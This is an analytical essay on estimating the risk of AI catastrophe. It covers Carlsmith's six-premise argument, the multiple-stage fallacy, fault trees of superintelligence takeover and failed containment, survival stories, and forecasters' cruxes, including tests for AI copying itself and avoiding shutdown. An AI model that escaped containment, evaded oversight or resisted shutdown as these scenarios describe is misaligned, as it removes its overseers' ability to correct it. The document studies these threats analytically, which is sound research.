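Multiplying the middle column gives the correct 39%, so the chain rule works here, but the probabilities in that column are hard to come up with. Few people who start at 0.63 would think to give 0.94 for the fifth premise. Someone who understood the problem but adjusted only half as far as they should at each step would give about 0.63, 0.71, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.78, and would end up with 20%. Yudkowsky warned about this mistake, in which people condition on the earlier stages but adjust too little.

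It is easier to start with the common cause, by asking how likely alignment is to be hard and how likely the five premises are if it is, than to ask how likely the fifth premise is given the other four. The answers are also more informative than the total of 39%. In this example the risk is 77% if alignment is hard and about 0.2% if it is easy, so almost all of the uncertainty is about whether alignment is hard.

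Learning that earlier premises are true does not always make later ones more likely. Carlsmith thinks that a frightening enough failure might lead to product recalls, new laws, or even a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. If so, a trillion dollars of damage could make the next step, the disempowerment of everyone, less likely than if people had received no warning. But damage on that scale would also suggest that the systems are powerful and that earlier precautions had failed. Carlsmith has to weigh these two effects in assigning 40% to premise 5, and a general warning about the multiple-stage fallacy does not help determine which is larger.

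### Experiments on splitting judgments

Psychologists have tested how splitting affects people's judgments, mostly on subjects far removed from AI. The results support some of what both sides say.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. Most preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The chance of seven in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so they chose the slightly worse bet. The high chance at each step apparently made the whole chain look more likely than it was. This supports Carlsmith's worry that people who judge a long story as a whole may not notice how much has to happen for it to come true.

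Van Gelder suggests that Yudkowsky's point about conditional probabilities might help explain why people fail to multiply the probabilities of successive stages. In ordinary life, someone who has got through six stages usually has a good chance at the seventh, whereas in independent draws of marbles, earlier successes don't change the chance of the next. Not multiplying, which misleads people about independent events, could therefore work reasonably well elsewhere.

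Other experiments show that people pay too little attention to what is missing from a list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. It had branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the complete diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to the last branch on average. Another group saw the diagram without three of the branches, to which the first group had attributed 39% of failures in total. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also noticed too little of what was missing.

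Carlsmith's "percentage point or two" for catastrophes outside his six premises is a judgment of the same kind. He may be right, since he lists some of these cases and finds them unlikely. But the experiment gives reason to suspect that anyone who works through a list of premises will underestimate whatever is not on it. The same goes for a sceptic's list of ways people could stop a dangerous AI system, which might leave out ways nobody has thought of yet.

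The researchers also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed a general account of such effects, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out what a description includes usually raises the total. In one of their studies, people estimated on average that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others, who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when people judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

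Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so spelling out the causes made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. The estimates changed because of how the researchers described the question.

This suggests that both sides of the debate about AI could be misled. Carlsmith's scenario fails if any of his six premises is false, so the list of premises is also a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. Considering each way separately may make safety seem more likely than it would as a single possibility. A list of ways for catastrophe to happen could have the opposite effect, and the essay title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* refers to this kind of error. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for these effects, because their size depends on the question and how it is divided.

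MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied whether people estimate an unfamiliar quantity more accurately by multiplying estimates of several others. In experiments with ten problems and 280 people, splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates of other quantities worse. People are also unsure about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to conditional probabilities for events that have never happened. The quantities in the experiments had known answers, and a person might easily be wrong about one by a factor of a thousand but could still know something useful about each of its parts.

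### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a well-made estimate depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered what this means for very small risks, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

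P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). The reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe is if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both. The first part of the sum is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

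One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

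Ord and colleagues judge whether an argument is sound by splitting it into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background, such as the laws of gravity. The model applies the theory to a particular case, such as one asteroid, and the calculations produce a number from the model. By the chain rule, the probability that all three are good enough is the probability that the theory is, times the probability that the model is given that the theory is, times the probability that the calculations are. The last probability is not conditional because they assume that arithmetic mistakes are independent of the other two parts. With made-up figures of 99%, 95% and 99.9%, the result is 94%, which leaves a 6% chance that something is wrong.

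In Carlsmith's case, the calculation is one line of multiplication and is easy to check. The theory would be something like the claim that capable planning systems tend to find power useful. The model would be the six premises, including the assumption that they cover most of the risk. A flaw is most likely in the theory or the model, and its probability is surely far higher than one in a thousand. But allowing for a flaw changes the total only modestly, because the original estimate of 5% is not tiny. If the argument has a 30% chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk given a flaw is 10%, the total is (0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 10%), or 6.5%. If the risk given a flaw is 1%, the total is 3.8%.

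The formula affects extreme estimates much more. Suppose a sceptic lists ten conditions for catastrophe, gives each a 10% probability, and concludes that the risk is one in ten billion. If there is a 10% chance that the sceptic has missed a route to catastrophe or a common cause of the conditions, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is at least one in a thousand, ten million times the original estimate. The same problem applies to arguments that a catastrophe is impossible, since they show this only if they are sound. Now suppose an argument implies that catastrophe is 99.9% likely. If it has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 50%, the overall probability falls to about 95%. Uncertainty about an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, as Ord and colleagues note.

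Small estimates can still be defended under the formula. A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it could be sound even when the first is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance when both are flawed, the possibility of mistakes adds only one in a billion to the risk. But the arguments must actually be independent. Two estimates that both assume developers would notice a deceptive system in testing could fail together, and counting them as separate support would repeat the mistake of treating five premises with a common cause as independent.

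## Combining several routes to catastrophe or survival

Carlsmith's product is the probability of one route to catastrophe. If there are several routes and any one is enough, a forecaster has to combine their probabilities, and the right formula depends on how the routes overlap:

- If the routes are exclusive, meaning that at most one can happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- If they are independent, P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)). The product is the chance that neither happens.
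- If they are correlated, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The subtraction avoids counting futures that contain both routes twice.

The formula for correlated routes always holds, and the other two are special cases of it.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an AI takeover, an engineered pandemic and a war started by AI each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 30% if no two can happen together and 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, if they are independent. Now suppose all three depend on how well governments regulate AI. Each has a 20% chance if governments regulate badly and no chance if they regulate well, and the two cases are equally likely. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³), or 24.4%, if the three are otherwise independent. If all three always happened together, it would be 10%.

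If each route's overall probability is held fixed, a shared cause lowers the probability that at least one happens and raises the probability that all of them do. The difference is small here because unlikely events seldom overlap. But if three routes each have a 50% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 87.5% if they are independent and only 50% if they always happen together.

### Which outcome needs many things to go right

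In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe needs several conditions to hold. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, thinks this gets things backwards. On his view it is survival that needs many conditions, and they fall into three groups:

- *The world.* Some way of using AI to prevent disaster must exist, a leading organisation must adopt it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
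- *The technical work.* Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an advanced system to study.
- *The organisation.* The first team to build such a system must care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and not leak the technology.

Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at more than 90% within our lifetimes. If survival required three groups of conditions to be met, each with an independent 40% chance, its probability would be 6.4%. But he concedes that the conditions are correlated, since people who can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every condition, its chance of survival is at least 10%, however many conditions he lists. His estimate therefore depends more on his low opinion of humanity's competence than on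 the number of conditions. He bases that opinion partly on the US government's response to COVID-19. He also grants that some conditions can replace others, since a good enough technical solution might make international coordination unnecessary.

A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list omits the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such an AI had only a 50% chance of succeeding, a 94% chance of failing to meet the conditions would mean a 47% chance of ruin. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and that machines should be able to far exceed it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to outperform people at science, which makes this part of the case disjunctive too. But being better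 at science does not guarantee winning a conflict, so titotal's premise still needs its own support.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report, which frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe. Lifland would instead start by asking how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a board-game term for a position from which a player is fairly confident of winning. One example would be the major developers agreeing to slow down while safe AI systems stop anyone from building dangerous ones.

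Lifland thinks starting from "avoid catastrophe" biases estimates downward because it leads readers to imagine one dangerous system, when the question is whether *every* developer will refrain from deploying one. With many developers, some premises may deserve very high probabilities, which people hesitate to give because they sound overconfident. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%. Carlsmith replied that framing the question around reaching a good outcome makes it too broad, because it brings in misuse, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity.

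The probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe add up to 100%, so someone who gets 5% from one framing and 30% from the other for the same outcome has made a mistake, though the mismatch does not show where. Lifland's higher figure is also only weak evidence of bias, because he and Carlsmith may expect different things of AI. And people could go for decades without either reaching a win condition or suffering a catastrophe.

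Listing many routes can inflate an estimate, just as listing many stages can deflate one (the multiple-stage fallacy). Suppose there are ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%. The probability that at least one occurs is 9.6%. A forecaster who thinks 1% sounds too confident and gives each route 5% will get 40%. People rarely publish a calculation like this, and more often say that the case for catastrophe "is disjunctive" and let the reader assume that so many possibilities must add up to a high probability. Soares's list of conditions for survival can inflate an estimate in the same way, because failing to meet any one of them is a route to catastrophe.

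### A fault tree for superintelligence

According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. Engineers draw such combinations as fault trees, which they have long used to study accidents at nuclear power plants. An AND gate means that an event requires everything below it, and an OR gate means that it requires only one of those things.

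Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. They consider only systems that grow out of a "seed AI", which improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than people. Two branches meet at an AND gate below the top event, and each branch needs three conditions:

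| The AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world | The AI uses its advantage unsafely |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | People fail to make its goals safe |
| People create a seed AI | It does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it |

All six conditions must hold, so up to this point the model is as conjunctive as Carlsmith's. OR gates appear lower down. For example, a seed AI could have a new design, copy a whole human brain, or come about in some other way. Copying a brain requires an AND gate, because someone has to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital description and run it as a simulation. Many of the OR gates include an "other" branch for unlisted routes. This is good practice, although people in the experiment on cars that won't start gave such a branch too little weight.

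Choosing the wrong gate in a fault tree can affect the result more than misestimating a probability. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the finished superintelligence, but in the next sentence they require both. They define containment as anything that stops the AI from gaining a dominant advantage, so it fails only if every barrier fails, and the gate should be AND. If there are two barriers and each has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 25% of the time with an AND gate and 75% of the time with an OR gate.

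In other places nobody knows which gate is right, and Barrett and Baum write "AND/OR?". For example, developers could build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. Any one of these may be enough, in which case the effort fails only if all four measures fail. Or all four may be necessary, since safe goals are useless if they do not last, and then a single failure is enough. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6% on the first assumption and 94% on the second. If the two assumptions are equally likely, it is 50%. Much of the disagreement between Soares and more hopeful writers is about how many safeguards have to work.

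Barrett and Baum add five interventions to the tree:

- boards that review risky research
- support for safety research
- enhancement of human abilities
- confinement built into an AI system
- the use of some AI systems to restrain others

The diagram shows each intervention as a decision, with arrows to the events it could influence. Review boards, for instance, have a separate arrow to each type of seed AI, because a board might find it easier to stop a large, dedicated project than a system that emerges from the internet. Human enhancement has arrows only to slow forms of self-improvement, because even enhanced people could not keep up with fast self-improvement. Enhancement could also raise the risk elsewhere in the tree if enhanced people built an unsafe AI.

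### From a tree to a network

One fact can affect several branches of a tree at once. Barrett and Baum note that creating a seed AI earlier could make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to make its goals safe. Suppose early and late creation are equally likely, and take these invented figures:

| | Containment fails | Goals are unsafe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
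| Early | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Late | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, which is too high. Unlike the difficulty of alignment in the earlier example, the date of creation makes one condition more likely and the other less likely, so it lowers the risk.

A network can show the date of creation once, with arrows to both containment and goals. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a large map of this kind, which builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map links the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic risk. Such a map can include views as well as events. For example, a view about how intelligence works can influence a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which affects the estimate of how much time there is for safety research.

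The project also set out to turn the map into software that takes probabilities, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* says could help with exploration, planning and decisions. A person can then change one belief and see what else in the model changes. But the numbers are much harder to supply than in a tree, where an AND gate needs only the probabilities of its inputs. In a network, an event with five yes-or-no influences may need a separate probability for each of their 32 combinations, and experts would have to estimate most of these without data.

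### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look at the question from the other side and divide up the ways in which humanity could survive. They want people who dismiss the risk to say which of these "survival stories" they expect, and argue that each faces a serious challenge:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The challenge is recent progress and the money and talent behind it.
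- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research. The challenge is that developers are in a race, and each gains by continuing.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful systems have no goals that lead them to destroy humanity. The challenge is that they may compete with people for resources and control.
- *Oversight.* People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The challenge is that small risks add up over the thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

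They treat the stories as layers of safety in a "Swiss cheese" model. Every slice has holes, and disaster gets through only if the holes line up. In a fault tree, the four failures would sit below an AND gate. To get the probability of destruction, one multiplies the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The paper works this out for several imaginary people:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
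|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in their chances of *survival*, which are 34% and 99.99%.)

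Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, one must then give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of saving it if the plateaus fail. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already reaches 75%, so the requirement is weaker than they suggest in calling it quite a strong attitude. Still, the calculation shows that anyone who takes the four challenges seriously cannot be nearly certain that humanity will survive.

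The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. He suggests another story, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones hold back the others. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept both points but expect the overestimate to be small, because they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive. If a fifth story had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 5%.

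Multiplying the probabilities of four failures can also lead to underestimating the risk, an instance of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the layers share weaknesses. For example, AI systems in conflict with people would be harder both to align and to oversee, so if alignment fails, oversight is more likely to fail too.

Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. Suppose, with invented figures, that preventing accidents raises oversight's chance of success from 40% to 50% but lowers the chance of a ban from 30% to 10%. The chance that both layers fail then rises from 42% to 45%. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes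 a similar tension between control and distribution. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties might prevent some disasters, but it could also concentrate power. Analyzing each route separately would miss such effects.

### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Barrett and Baum's tree leads to a superintelligence that dominates the world and then causes a disaster. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk *decisive*, because the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. She contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. These disruptions could include disinformation, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, which researchers usually classify as social or ethical harms rather than existential ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also divides large-scale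 social risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative.

A tree with one decisive event fits this kind of catastrophe badly. OR gates are wrong because no single disruption is sufficient, and AND gates are wrong because no particular one is necessary. Suppose there are ten possible disruptions, each with an independent 10% chance, and society collapses if at least four happen. The chance of collapse is 1.3%. Doubling the chance of each disruption to 20% raises the chance of collapse more than ninefold, to 12%. Engineers can handle such a threshold with a gate that counts failures. But Kasirzadeh also expects disruptions to reinforce one another. For example, disinformation might weaken trust in government, which would make the next wave more effective. An ordinary fault tree cannot represent this feedback because it has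 no loops.

How likely the accumulative route is depends on how fast societies recover. If courts, markets and voters repair most of the damage from each disruption before the next, the damage may never build up to a collapse. Kasirzadeh's distinction identifies a route that a list of takeover scenarios leaves out, but it does not show that the route is likely.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised accumulative risk as a problem for the survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues answered that their model can include it, because the model covers thousands of years and they would not count it as a "technical plateau" if relatively weak AI slowly drove humanity to extinction. But they concede that the model leaves out some failures, such as a nuclear war between the United States and China over the race to build AI, before anyone has built a powerful system. Their figure is therefore not an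 upper bound on the total risk of catastrophe from AI, even though it could be too high for the routes it covers.

### Joining scenarios to numbers

In 2016 Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to their tree because they thought estimating them properly would take much more research. Several recent efforts have set out to do some of that work, including *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), on which Baum was an adviser. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both building scenarios that trace each causal step from a source of danger to the harm and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimation includes how the steps depend on one another.

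Touzet and colleagues find that most existing work separates scenario building from risk estimation. AI companies publish scores for what their models can do, but a score is only an input to a risk estimate. A model that does well on a hacking test adds little risk if no criminal uses it or if the likely targets are well defended. Regulators also can't compare a scenario with other dangers if it comes without probabilities.

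Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes scenarios and deliberately leaves out numbers. The paper traces six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, from hazard to event to consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. The paper also classifies each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it follows a direct path or emerges from feedback loops. Chin recommends traditional risk analysis for direct paths and complex-systems methods for risks that emerge from feedback loops, which is consistent with the difficulty of applying fault trees to accumulative risk.

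*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) goes further and produces numbers:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios and break them into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
2. Estimate the harm without help from AI.
3. Estimate how each part of the scenario changes with AI, given the model's scores on hacking tests. Both human experts and language models supply estimates.
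4. Join the parts in a Bayesian network, a network in which each item has probabilities that depend on the items leading to it.
5. Draw many random values from the estimates and run them through the network, which gives a range of results instead of a single figure.

Expected harm rises if AI increases both the number of attacks and their success rate. In a simplified example with invented figures, suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year without AI, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm is $12 million, or 2.4 times as much. Estimating the two factors separately also shows how much each contributes. More attacks alone would raise the harm to $7.5 million, and a higher success rate alone would raise it to $8 million.

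Cyberattacks suit this method because they already happen, so researchers can compare the baseline with records of real attacks and losses. A takeover by a superintelligence has no such baseline. A Bayesian network could still combine people's judgments about it consistently, but the range of results would reflect the uncertainty those people report, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

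## Finding the premises on which people disagree

Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%. To find the premises on which they disagree, they can each assign a probability to every premise in a shared list, assuming the earlier premises are true, and then divide one person's figure for each premise by the other's. These ratios multiply to the ratio between their totals, so a premise contributes little to the disagreement if its ratio is close to 1 and a lot if its ratio is 100.

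### Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith published the probabilities that reviewers of his report gave for its six premises. The table shows some of them. Reviewers could state a total probability without calculating it from the premises.

| Reviewer | 1. APS systems feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
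|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
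| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's product is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 400 on alignment difficulty and a factor of 80 on disempowerment. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so each premise's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the total. The base-10 logarithm of 233,000 is 5.37, and those of 400 and 80 are 2.60 and 1.90, so these two premises account for about 84% of the gap. Incentives account for another 11%. Thorstad is slightly more pessimistic than Carlsmith on premises 1 and 6.

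Thorstad's comments are consistent with his estimates. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. His doubt about instrumental convergence explains his low estimate for alignment difficulty, because if few systems would seek power, it should not be hard to build ones that don't.

But a premise's share of the gap on a logarithmic scale does not measure its practical importance. If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, his total would rise 400-fold and still be below 0.01%. If he also adopted Carlsmith's figure for disempowerment, the total would be 0.7%. Very small probabilities are also hard to state precisely. Someone who finds a premise extremely unlikely may have little reason to write 0.1% instead of 1%, but the choice changes the total by a factor of ten.

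Aschenbrenner's overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, though they give the same figures for premises 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner's other three figures are lower by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9, which multiply to about ten. If they agreed on any one of these three premises, most of the disagreement would remain.

People can also agree on the total for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both say 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be feasible by 2070 but that, if the first three premises hold, they will almost certainly cause high-impact failures. The anonymous reviewer expects APS systems to be feasible by then but doubts that they will cause such failures. If both learned that APS systems were feasible and kept their other figures, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, and the anonymous reviewer's to only 2.5%.

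Soares gave the highest total, above 77%, but his estimates do not fit in the table because he merged several premises. He put 85% on premise 1, 95% on something like premise 3 assuming only premise 1, and 95% on catastrophe if both hold. Assuming that APS systems are feasible, he thinks catastrophe is about 90% likely, while Carlsmith thinks it is about 8% likely. They therefore disagree mostly about the later premises, but Soares's figures don't show which ones.

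Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he states. If all of the difference comes from catastrophes outside Carlsmith's six premises, he must think there is a 38% chance of catastrophe if at least one premise is false. Or he may think his six figures are too low, since he raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. They average about 87%, and an average of 93% would give 65%. He also argued for deferring at least a little to pessimists, which could raise his total without changing his figure for any particular premise. Whichever explanation is right, a critic who disputed only his six figures would miss part of the reason for his view.

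### Superforecasters on the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the probability of each premise. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Their median estimates were 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, which were higher than Carlsmith's, and 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three, which were much lower.

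Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises gives 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They therefore thought it more likely than he did that people will have strong incentives to build APS systems and will find them hard to align. But their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters seem to expect people to prevent, contain or survive the failures. Arguing to them that alignment is hard would be pointless, because they already accept this more readily than he does.

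The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, although their medians for the premises multiply to only 0.2%. Such a gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 20% to each. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but two of the three people's own estimates multiply to 9%. A group's medians can show roughly where it differs from Carlsmith, but they do not represent a single person's argument.

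Two of the superforecasters' answers also depend on matters other than forecasting. They gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the answers are compatible because the two terms are defined differently, but he is not sure the difference is enough to explain such a large gap. Premise 6, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is largely an ethical question. Carlsmith is less inclined to defer to superforecasters on it, since a good record of predicting events doesn't obviously give them authority on ethics.

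### Measuring how much a question matters

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main conclusion. Carlsmith's premises are cruxes for many people, but nobody can wait to see whether premise 5 is true. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute therefore looked for cruxes that events would settle sooner, and measured the usefulness of each by its "value of information", the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their credence.

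Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe is 10%. They think there is a 20% chance of a certain warning event, which would raise their credence to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. These figures are consistent, because (0.2 × 30%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 10%. On average the answer would change their credence by (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 5) = 8 percentage points. A more dramatic event might raise their credence to 60%, but if it has only a 1% chance of happening, the average change is about 1 point. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would change their credence by 18 points on average, so the two questions are worth about 44% and 6% of the maximum. (The figures are invented, and the calculation is a simplified version of the researchers' measure.)

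McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this idea to find better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each:

1. The interviewee estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in population to below 5,000.
2. The interviewee named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change this estimate. Most interviews traced a path of increasingly strong warning signs over several decades.
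3. The interviewee re-estimated the risk on the assumption that each event had happened.
4. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

The last step can change a vague worry substantially. For example, one question about people losing power to administrative AI systems resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several specified things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

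Eight superforecasters then judged the questions. Among questions settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites (p = .025, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about one time in forty if there were no real difference). Among questions settled between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

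However, the popular questions set a very low standard, since the best of them was worth 0.28% of the maximum. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectively, was worth 6.3%. All eight judges were relatively sceptical, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. They predicted how they would change their minds, which may differ from how they actually do. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the questions start to resolve in 2030.

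Experts and superforecasters also seemed to find different questions informative, though the samples were too small to be sure. Both groups found questions about concrete harm from AI useful, but questions about whether developers had aligned advanced systems mattered more to the experts. This fits the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises, because someone who thinks people will probably cope with misaligned systems has less to learn from whether alignment succeeds.

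### Sceptics and concerned experts work together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more direct attempt to find out why people disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together on a question. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Neither group was therefore a random sample of people who share its view.

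The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

One of the best near-term cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair of participants.

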